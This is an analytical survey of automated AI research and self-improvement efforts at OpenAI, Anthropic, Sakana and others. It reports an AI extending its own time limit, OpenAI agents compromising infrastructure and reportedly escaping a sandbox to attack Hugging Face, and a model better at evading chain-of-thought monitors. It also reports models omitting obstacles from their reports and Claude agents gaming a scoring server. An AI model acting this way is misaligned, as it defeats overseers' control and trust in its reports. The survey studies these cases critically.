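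The NanoGPT Speedrun was harder because people had been competing on it for about two years. According to 机器之心, 83 recorded contributions had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to 79.7 seconds, an average cut of roughly 4% each. Recursive's system started from the current record and cut the time by another 2.8%. That is slightly below the long-run average, but at least as large as the cuts recent human contributors have made.

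The system made this saving through three changes. It used lower-precision numbers in more of the calculation and rewrote a kernel to recalculate some values instead of storing them. It also added random noise to the training updates, reducing the noise to zero as training went on.

On SOL-ExecBench, a score of 0.5 matches a standard implementation and 1.0 is the estimated limit of the hardware. Raising the score from 0.699 to 0.754 closed 18% of the remaining gap to that limit. This may be the most informative result about automation, because few engineers can write fast kernels and Recursive's team did not specialise in this work. The team says the ideas came from the system, not from their own expertise.

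These are real improvements, and Recursive released code so others can inspect them. Still, people supplied the benchmarks, the scores, the starting code and the defences against cheating. Recursive says it chose the three tasks partly because they have clear measures and fast feedback, so we can't judge from the results how the system would do on a question like the AI Scientist's.

The improvements were also to small models and kernels, not to the research system. Better kernels could make the system cheaper to run, but a nanochat model will not make it better at research. According to the organisers of a July 2026 talk by Socher, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* distinguishes truly self-improving research systems from short autoresearch runs. By that standard, Recursive has published progress on short autoresearch runs and has promised a self-improving system.

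### Socher's case against fearing a runaway

In December 2026, Recursive CEO Richard Socher gave three reasons for thinking that fears of self-improving AI are overblown (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Recursive CEO Richard Socher’s 3 reasons self-improving AI won’t end in apocalypse*).

Socher argues that physical limits would slow any runaway self-improvement. A factory in which robots build more robots would still need supplies, and an AI that improves itself needs compute. This is a reasonable argument against an overnight explosion, but it is weaker against fast improvement in software, which could happen on chips that a company already owns. Socher also sees self-improvement as a matter of degree, with people at Recursive defining the rewards and the environments. Their control depends on how well they define the rewards. The AI Scientist, for example, extended its own time limit.

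Socher's second reason is that a company that had spent billions on a badly misaligned AI would turn it off, because customers would not want it. Yet Socher also gave an example of an AI going wrong without failing commercially at first. An AI told to raise customer satisfaction scores might send bots to give five-star ratings. If it were then told that the ratings must come from real customers, it might give each customer a $1,000 gift certificate. A company would soon notice the cost of the certificates, but it might not notice a subtler fault. Lichtenberg points out that the argument also assumes the AI can be turned off.

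The third reason is that a pause in AI development would mainly benefit whoever is ahead, and other countries would not stop until they were in the lead. Even if this is right, it's an argument only against a pause, not against the possibility of a runaway.

Socher does accept some dangers, and called AI that keeps getting better at hacking "a major issue". Recursive has released Flint, a 40-billion-parameter coding model that can run on a laptop, hoping that openness will reduce fear. Outsiders can learn a lot about Flint by using it, but less about the system that Recursive is building to improve AI.

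### Sakana AI's bet on modest compute

Sakana AI set up its RSI Lab in Tokyo in 2026 to redesign AI development with AI. The lab plans to train "agent-native" models, designed from the start to act over many steps instead of chatting. These would power a future AI Scientist, which would then design better agent-native models. At the next stage, agents would write and test the code for their own underlying models.

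Sakana AI stands out for its claim that AI research can be automated without the enormous computing clusters of the largest American and Chinese companies. It argues that Japan has strong researchers but less compute, so the country has to find methods that learn more from each experiment. If Sakana AI succeeded, many more countries and institutions could build advanced AI.

Sakana AI's main evidence is ShinkaEvolve's efficient search. It also cites ALE-Agent, which came first in a programming contest against 804 human participants. The contest win is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Sakana AI gives conflicting accounts of how much compute ALE-Agent used. The company says in one place that the agent drew on "massive inference-time scaling", meaning a lot of compute while solving the problem, and in another that it won without "burning more inference".

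Sakana's own *Nature* paper also casts doubt on the lab's plan, since the AI Scientist's papers improved with more compute and stronger base models. Efficient search can reduce the number of experiments, but the plan depends on training a competitive base model cheaply, which the lab has not yet shown it can do.

### Discovery Loop and other start-ups

In August 2026 senior researchers Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le left Google to start Discovery Loop. Dean was Google's chief scientist, and Le had worked on neural architecture search a decade earlier. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Google will invest in the company and provide its cloud computing.

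Discovery Loop aims to automate science in general. According to GeekWire, its systems would propose experiments, run them, evaluate the results and repeat the cycle thousands of times. Radical Ventures, one of its investors, says the team will begin by automating machine learning research, then move on to areas such as medicine and clean energy. Shimel (2026), in *Beyond Superintelligence*, describes the company as effectively its own first customer, because better machine learning would improve the tools it uses for everything else.

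So far the company has a plan and founders with a track record, but no published results. FutureSearch's median forecast is that the company will reach its first milestones in mid-to-late 2028. FutureSearch also found no formal safety framework at the company and no recruitment for dedicated safety staff.

Two smaller companies make narrower claims but have more results. Autoscience says ICLR workshops accepted papers by its AI before they accepted the AI Scientist's. Intology says its system, Zochi, got a paper into the main proceedings of a leading conference on language research, which is harder than getting one into a workshop. People checked Zochi's results before submission and communicated with the reviewers.

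Autoscience now sells automated machine learning research to businesses, starting with uses such as fraud detection. Its chief executive, Eliot Cowan, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the objective was to "compress a decade of machine learning research into months". An accepted workshop paper is very little evidence that the company can do this.

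## OpenAI's automated AI researcher

OpenAI trains its own models, so if its agents find a better training method, it can use that method to train the next model. Agents built on that model may be better at finding further improvements. In contrast, the AI Scientist's discoveries don't go into the language model that runs it, because another company trains that model.

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called researchers' use of AI to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" (Fortune, 2025). He accepted that this was not the same as an AI updating its own code autonomously. In October 2025 the company set deadlines of September 2026 for an automated "research intern" and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI says it met the first deadline.

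### What the two goals mean

By the definition in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, a research intern is an AI system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research. Some of these must be large enough to keep a skilled person busy for several days.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the 2028 system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reported that building an automated researcher had become the company's "North Star" for the next few years. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, imagined "a whole research lab in a data center".

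On Epoch AI's scale, the intern is probably at AL3 for most research tasks and AL4 for some. The automated researcher sounds like AL4 for nearly all of them, since OpenAI still describes it as working under human supervision. Neither would be RSI in the strong sense, but a laboratory where AI led most of the work might move much faster, so meeting the 2028 goal could matter a great deal even without a closed loop.

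### How GPT-5.3-Codex helped to create itself

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent, Codex, and called it "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) gives these examples:

- Training: researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run. It also proposed fixes and built applications that helped them see how the new model's behaviour differed from that of earlier ones.
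- Scaffold: engineers used Codex to adapt the scaffold to the new model, find bugs in how it presented information to the model, and work out why it was reusing so little stored data.
- Deployment: the model adjusted the number of graphics processors in service as traffic rose and fell.
- Testing: one researcher wanted to know how much more work the model did per turn. It wrote simple text-matching rules to count things like clarifying questions, applied them to all the session logs, and reported the result.

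Early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex helped improve later ones, so OpenAI's phrase is accurate in a limited sense. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called the headline "Codex built itself" an overstatement, because some other software companies use AI for similar jobs. The jobs are similar, but a bank that uses Codex to debug its payment system doesn't improve Codex by doing so.

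There is no estimate of how long the work would have taken without Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 64.0% for its predecessor. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems, it scored 56.8% and its predecessor 56.4%. OpenAI credits the recent improvements in Codex to research projects lasting months or years, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of either gain came from the model's help.

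### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

According to the September report, the median OpenAI researcher (ranked by agent use) made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, these rates would come to $150,000 and $1.75 million, although the real cost to OpenAI is presumably lower.

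Until June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the people in the research organisation worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for each human workday, or 24.8 agent-hours per person per working day.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's six phases of research. Every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. High-level planning still made up only a minimal share of the output.

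This method probably understates planning, since a decision may take one paragraph while the program that carries it out takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

The figures on technical help may be the most convincing, because they reflect a change in what researchers do. They now post less often in one of the main internal channels for technical support. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for people with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers would probably have kept asking colleagues if the agents' answers had been poor.

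### Success on longer tasks

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded at tasks that researchers had given them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to complete them. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups.

The agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks. Humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

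Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run slows down after a day. The agent spends an hour checking the network, the researcher tells it to look at how the data is loading, and the agent finds and fixes the fault. This would be a success with one intervention, even though the researcher supplied the most important idea. Counting interventions doesn't distinguish this case from one where the researcher made only a minor correction.

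The rise in success rates is also hard to interpret, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. As they learn what agents do well and delegate more of it, success rates could rise even if the agents don't improve. Researchers could also become more ambitious and delegate harder tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and these may include much of the work that is most like research, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

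### Why more agent-hours may not mean faster progress

Kahn says that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each day that its researchers work. This goes further than OpenAI's claim, since 3.1 is a ratio of running time. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, also notes that the figure may sound like extra researchers. But six hours that an agent spends on a dead end add as much to the total as six hours on a useful experiment. A researcher might also start four agents on the same problem and use only one result.

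Code volume has a similar problem, because a 5,000-line program may do no more than a 500-line one. Even the number of experiments is ambiguous. In August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown significantly, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

Speeding up one part of research also makes the other parts more important. If agents make a share *f* of the work *k* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

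1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

If agents do 60% of the work five times as fast, research as a whole goes about 1.9 times as fast. Even if that 60% took no time, research would go only 2.5 times as fast. The remaining 40% can include waiting for compute and deciding what to try next.

OpenAI also says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of activity. It still thinks the data fits the impression of many of its staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". That seems likely, but the published figures don't show how large the effect is. A better measure would compare how long OpenAI takes to achieve a given improvement in its models with how long it would take using the same compute but no agents.

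### A milestone that OpenAI graded itself

Gear Live (2026) points out that OpenAI set the research intern goal, wrote the definition, measured the results and published the grade. It also notes how much the definition limits the claim: the tasks are well-defined, a person directs the work, and the longest tasks take days, not months.

The definition also doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. An agent that completed one in five of its three-day tasks, after several corrections from a researcher, could arguably qualify, and so could a far more useful agent that completed nearly all of them after a single instruction. OpenAI's claim to have met the goal is plausible, but a goal defined this loosely is easy to meet.

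OpenAI measures itself, as does Anthropic, which compiles a comparable index. Outsiders could check OpenAI's claim more easily if it published its agents' success rate on tasks lasting several days and how much help the agents needed.

### Training restrictions in July and August 2026

On July 20, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down the service that provided containers, isolated environments where agents can run code, for training. It later restored the service with significant extra restrictions, and the compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted.

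During this period OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, in response to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Kahn, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a testing environment and launched the attack autonomously. Some research continued during the pause, and most of the reinforcement learning on the new Astra class of models was meant to test the safety and security improvements.

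A second set of restrictions followed on August 7, when preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI says a model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The new restrictions allowed researchers to use Astra only in higher-security research environments.

In the following week, the graphics processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI says the increase made up for about 85% of the decrease. From these percentages, we can work out that Astra-class models had accounted for about a quarter of the total:

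| Share of the original allocation | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Compute for one class of models fell by more than half at the time of the restrictions, but total compute fell by only about 2%. Researchers also told the company that they had found other uses for the compute they could no longer use on Astra.

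The data covers only one week at one company, and the total allocation doesn't measure the value of the work. Researchers presumably used Astra because they thought it was the best use of that compute, so progress may have slowed by more than 2%. But the data suggests that restricting only a laboratory's most dangerous model would leave plenty of compute for improving its other models. OpenAI draws a similar lesson, and wants discussions about the pace of AI progress to cover what happens to restricted compute.

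### OpenAI's position on full RSI

OpenAI admits that it has not yet found a safe way to reach "aligned, full RSI". It wants to automate research partly because automated researchers could also work on safety, but says this doesn't necessarily make rapid RSI a good outcome to pursue. It thinks the decision to pursue it should depend on whether people can stay in control and on informed democratic choices. It also thinks governments should require AI companies, including OpenAI, to track their progress towards RSI publicly. Willison noticed that the report doesn't spell out the acronym. "Full RSI" suggests the strong sense, but OpenAI doesn't say exactly what separates partial from full RSI.

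On the same day, Pachocki (2026) published a more personal account, *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki strongly expects that AI could keep improving at its recent speed until it reaches RSI, and bases this on internal results that the essay doesn't describe. If development stays on its current path, Pachocki expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as recent ones, with AI systems increasingly driving their own development.

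Pachocki's explanation of why AI improves is quite different from the seed AI hypothesis. Pachocki regards computing power as the main cause, and thinks new algorithms are largely discovered by people in the course of using a lot of it. On this view, automated research is "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". If this is right, a self-improving AI would still need more and more hardware, which counts against the claim that it would need little outside help. AI might eventually design better hardware, as Pachocki expects, but someone would still have to make it.

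OpenAI checks for hidden misbehaviour mainly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Pachocki also warns in the essay that OpenAI's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing", for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages in training. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it out.

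According to Pachocki, no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

Yet Pachocki also says that OpenAI focuses its research on RSI because that is the only way to stay at the frontier, and that the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI. Kahn calls this argument circular, since the proposed defence against powerful AI is to build more powerful AI. The argument makes some sense for a single company that can't stop its rivals, but less for the whole industry, because each company's defensive system is also one of the powerful AIs that the others want to defend against. Pachocki seems to recognise this,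 and says that greatly accelerating AI research is not necessarily the right collective choice for researchers.

### The first High rating for AI self-improvement

OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities include a separate test of how much a model helps with AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the version that OpenAI published in 2025, self-improvement has two thresholds:

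- High: the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.
- Critical: the model can fully automate AI research. It might show this by being a superhuman research scientist. Or it might produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

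On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated High, and GPT-6.2 Sol, which fell below that threshold. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that Astra is the first model it has deployed externally at this level. The statement does not rule out that an earlier internal model also reached it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates evaluations for the High threshold from assessments included only for information. The threshold is hard to test because a benchmark can measure whether a model does an engineer's tasks but not how much it adds to the work of every researcher. The comparison with 2024 makes testing harder still, because OpenAI's record of experiments per researcher begins in January 2025.

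A High rating is a stronger claim than the research intern milestone because it compares the model to an experienced engineer. But an engineer who assists a researcher doesn't have to decide what the laboratory should study, so the rating is not evidence that Astra has research taste. The second test for Critical is much closer to what seed AI requires, since it measures how quickly models improve and whether the faster pace lasts.

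Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for admitting that Astra had reached High, but doubts that its safeguards would be enough when they mattered most. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Both new models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That is a serious fault in a research assistant, because someone who delegates a three-day task may see little of the work except the report.

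## Anthropic's use of Claude to build Claude

Anthropic, like OpenAI, uses its current models to help build the next ones. In June 2026 it published figures on this in *When AI builds itself*, covering both engineering, such as writing code and keeping training runs going, and research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Claude now does most of the coding. In research it is very good at reaching a goal that someone else has set, but much less reliable at choosing the goal.

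### More code, and how much more work

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. Its share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released the first version of Claude Code, its coding agent. The 80% figure is probably a slight underestimate, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and the rest of the code includes files that other software generated.

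In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Claude also began to write code faster than people could review it. Anthropic now has Claude check proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic tested this on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

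Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but people had put them off for a reason, and making them doesn't speed up the next model by four years.

In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how their output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI, counting only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

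That seems right, because nobody can observe the month they would have had without Claude. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, makes a similar criticism of an earlier Anthropic risk report. METR cites its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to surveys like this. It also argues that the risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

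### A test of training speed

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model. The released model has to make this code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, much as AlphaEvolve does.

In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026 Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

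The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from the code that trains Claude, so a 52-fold speedup here doesn't mean that Anthropic could train Claude 52 times as fast. But the starting code is the same for every model, so the rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that Claude has become much better at speeding up code.

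### Claude's choices of what to try next

Anthropic also tried to measure research taste. It looked through Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It then showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

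Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's decision was known to be poor, so the results don't show whether Claude has better judgement than a researcher. Someone who always suggested a different approach would probably do fairly well. Anthropic therefore repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

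Suppose that every decision belongs to one of these two groups, and that Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time in the first and 20% in the second. If researchers choose poorly in a share *p* of cases, Mythos Preview wins more than half overall only if

0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) > 0.5

This requires *p* to be above about 68%. Researchers at a leading laboratory probably don't choose poorly that often. Claude could still help a lot by making suggestions only when researchers are about to go wrong, but they usually recognise those moments only afterwards. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative than the 64% itself.

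Anthropic argues that research taste may matter less than people think, because big ideas like the transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude does this work well, so each researcher can direct far more of it, even if Claude never learns to choose research directions. This is a reasonable argument that AI will speed up a laboratory, but it doesn't show that Anthropic will reach a closed loop, because people would still be choosing the directions. Anthropic also accepts that good judgement might not come from more data and compute, and could require a new idea.

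### Nine agents and an open safety problem

In April 2026 Wen and colleagues gave Claude agents a research problem to work on by themselves. The problem, known as weak-to-strong supervision, was whether a weak model can train a stronger one to do better than the weak model. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are.

The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. The weak "teacher", a model with half a billion parameters, labelled the training examples and got some of them wrong. The strong "student", which had 4 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

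share recovered = (student trained by teacher − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

For example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the student to 65% using the teacher's labels has recovered a quarter of the gap.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and recovered 23% of the gap at best. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five more days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in compute and model use, or $22 per agent-hour. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours between them, so the agents had about seven times as long. Agent-hours are cheap enough that this is a real advantage, but the comparison is not between equal amounts of work.

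Each agent had its own sandbox and could post findings to a shared forum and send its predictions to a server for scoring. The agents chose which experiments to run. One idea, which recovered 75% of the gap, was to use the student's internal representation of each example to look for mistakes in the teacher's labels. A label was more likely to be right if most examples that the student represented similarly had the same label. The agent combined this with a few other checks and trained the student on the best half of the examples.

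People still supplied a good deal:

- the problem, the data and the formula for the score
- working code for the earlier methods
- a different starting direction for each agent, such as changing how much weight each training example gets

The starting directions were vague, but they made a big difference. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. But the agents did worse when Wen and colleagues prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, because the agents could no longer run a quick test before committing to a full experiment.

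Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, suggests that many easily generated ideas could make up for a lack of research taste. That may be true for problems where results can be scored quickly and reliably. In this experiment, though, some of the variety came from the people who wrote the starting directions.

### Gaming, and the test on a production model

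The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In tests on mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. In tests on code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents worked out the correct labels for the main task by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the scoring server returned a higher score.

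Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic detected them and disqualified the entries. But the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so even legitimate methods had many chances to fit the test data, and the 97% is probably somewhat too high.

The methods were tested more fairly on data that the agents hadn't used. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code, which was still double the researchers' code result. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on code, because it relied heavily on the student's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

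Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system. The method finds wrong labels by comparing the teacher's labels with the strong model's own preferences. It raised the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance. On Anthropic's data, Sonnet 4's preferences between the two answers were too weak to correct many labels.

Wen and colleagues suspect that their setup partly caused the failure, because they asked the model to reply only "A" or "B" and did not let it reason first. They also tested only this method, which had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment, and not the one that had recovered 97%. The failure therefore doesn't show that automated research can't help with production models, though it fits their broader finding that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they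 were developed on.

The experiment did not make any of the nine agents better at research. But reliable methods for weak-to-strong supervision could matter for self-improvement. Anthropic suggests using them to train agents to judge research that can't be scored automatically, such as a project plan. Such agents would provide the evaluator that most of the systems in earlier sections lack.

### The R&D Automation Index

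In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish a measure of how much of its research and development Claude does, using Epoch AI's automation levels. IT之家 describes how it works:

1. Anthropic took a sample of its work in July 2026 from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. This gave it about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models.
2. It sorted them into a tree with 542 nodes, from broad areas down to 378 of the most specific categories.
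3. Claude investigated how people and AI did the work in these categories.
4. A separate copy of Claude then assigned each an automation level.

By August, Claude was leading about 26% of the work (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The rise is large even if the exact figures are off. At AL4, people mostly supervise, so about a quarter of the work seems to have moved from close direction to supervision over six months. But the share of work doesn't measure the share of progress, because a single task, such as deciding to start a large training run, may matter more than a thousand bug fixes. A sample of recent tasks will also include work that people take on only because Claude makes it easy, like the 800 fixes in April. Such work raises Claude's share without reducing the work people already had.

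Anthropic published figures on oversight alongside the index. In August, a system that checks agents' actions before they are carried out blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 go to a person. Most oversight of Claude's work is therefore automatic too. This may be unavoidable with so many agents, but it means people depend on the monitors to find the few transcripts they need to see.

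### When Claude rates its own contribution

Claude did much of the work that the index covers and investigated who had done it. A separate copy of Claude then assigned the ratings, which prevented any run from grading its own report, but both copies may share biases, including a preference for work by similar models.

Incomplete records may be a bigger problem than favouritism. An agent's log contains every command it ran, but a researcher may make the crucial decision in a conversation or on a walk and never write it down. A rater that sees only the records could conclude that Claude led a project when a person had already decided what mattered.

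More than 64% of the work was rated AL3, one level below "leads" (AL4). If the rater became slightly more lenient about what counts as leading, much of that work could move to AL4 without any change in what people do.

Other evidence in *When AI builds itself* also depends on Claude's judgement. Anthropic reports that Claude Code succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, and a Claude judge decided which sessions had succeeded. The judge counted a session as a success if the agent had clearly completed the task without needing correction, which at least ties the rating to something the user did.

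In the test of research decisions, Claude preferred the human choice about 80% of the time when that choice had been good, which is some evidence that it isn't a hopelessly biased judge. A simple check on the index would be to have the people who did a sample of the tasks rate them without seeing Claude's ratings. If the two sets of ratings mostly agreed, the 26% figure would be much more convincing.

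Outsiders may eventually be able to check too. Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, who would monitor measures like the index with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. It is unclear how much they could publish, since Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

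### Continuing while calling for a slowdown

Anthropic says it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the development of the most advanced AI. It continues to develop such AI. In June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it.

Anthropic argues that a company that stopped alone would only change who was in the lead, possibly to someone less careful. A pause would have to include well-resourced laboratories in several countries, and they would have to agree on what would start and end it and who would decide. Verification is the hardest part, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, the chips have many other uses, and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. Anthropic cites nuclear arms control as evidence that verification is possible,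 but notes that those systems took decades to build.

Critics doubted that anything would come of Anthropic's warning. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the company gave few specifics. It quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa: "I don’t think it’s a genuine call to slow down". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* takes the warning seriously, but argues that Anthropic understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling the technology. It cites the eightfold increase in code as evidence of rapid acceleration, although Anthropic itself thinks that figure overstates productivity.

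The company's position became more specific in the autumn, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve AI more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. It instead proposed laws that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement".

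According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. This is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic has also delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks.

A waiting period limits how many generations of models can be built in a year. Even if building each one took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. Anthropic's own limit would therefore have little effect at present, when a new generation takes months, but it could matter if AI cut that to a few weeks. A wait does not limit how much better each generation is, so a single generation could still bring a very large improvement.

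The six-week delay is a better answer to Giansiracusa, because Anthropic accepted a disadvantage before its competitors had agreed to do the same. But the delay is short, and Anthropic chose its length.

Companies would need a shared measure to slow down together. After Pachocki published the history of OpenAI's pretraining loss, Kaplan did the same for Anthropic in December. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Pachocki suggested that laboratories promise not to pass certain levels of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed this but warned of drawbacks, including that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within a limit while its models became much better at programming and research.

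### Who would control the pace

Some critics object less to the pace than to who would set it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. That advantage doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason for a government or another outside body to write and enforce the rules.

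Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, has objected to the concentration of power. Anthropic illustrated the concern in June 2026, when it limited the use of Claude for frontier AI research. If a company can use its best model to improve its next one, but others can't use that model for the same purpose, the company's lead may grow with each generation. Universities and small companies would suffer most, because they can't train a comparable model of their own. Such limits might improve safety by slowing the spread of self-improving AI, but they also leave fewer people able to study it or check the company's claims.

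Anthropic later withdrew the limits. Its staff can still use new models before customers do, as they did with Mythos Preview.

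## Other large developers: Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Zhipu and MiniMax

OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how much their models contribute to their own research. Six other large developers have published much less, and their goals range from full automation to keeping people permanently involved. Two Chinese companies, Zhipu and MiniMax, give the most detailed accounts of the six, describing particular jobs their models did. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft have mostly offered statements by their leaders.

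### Google DeepMind

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, said it was not yet known whether the self-improvement loop could run without a human. He expected automation to come sooner in coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, than in the natural sciences, where checking an answer may require an experiment. He also thought it was harder to come up with a good question than to answer one. AI research falls in between, since some results are quick to check and others need a large training run.

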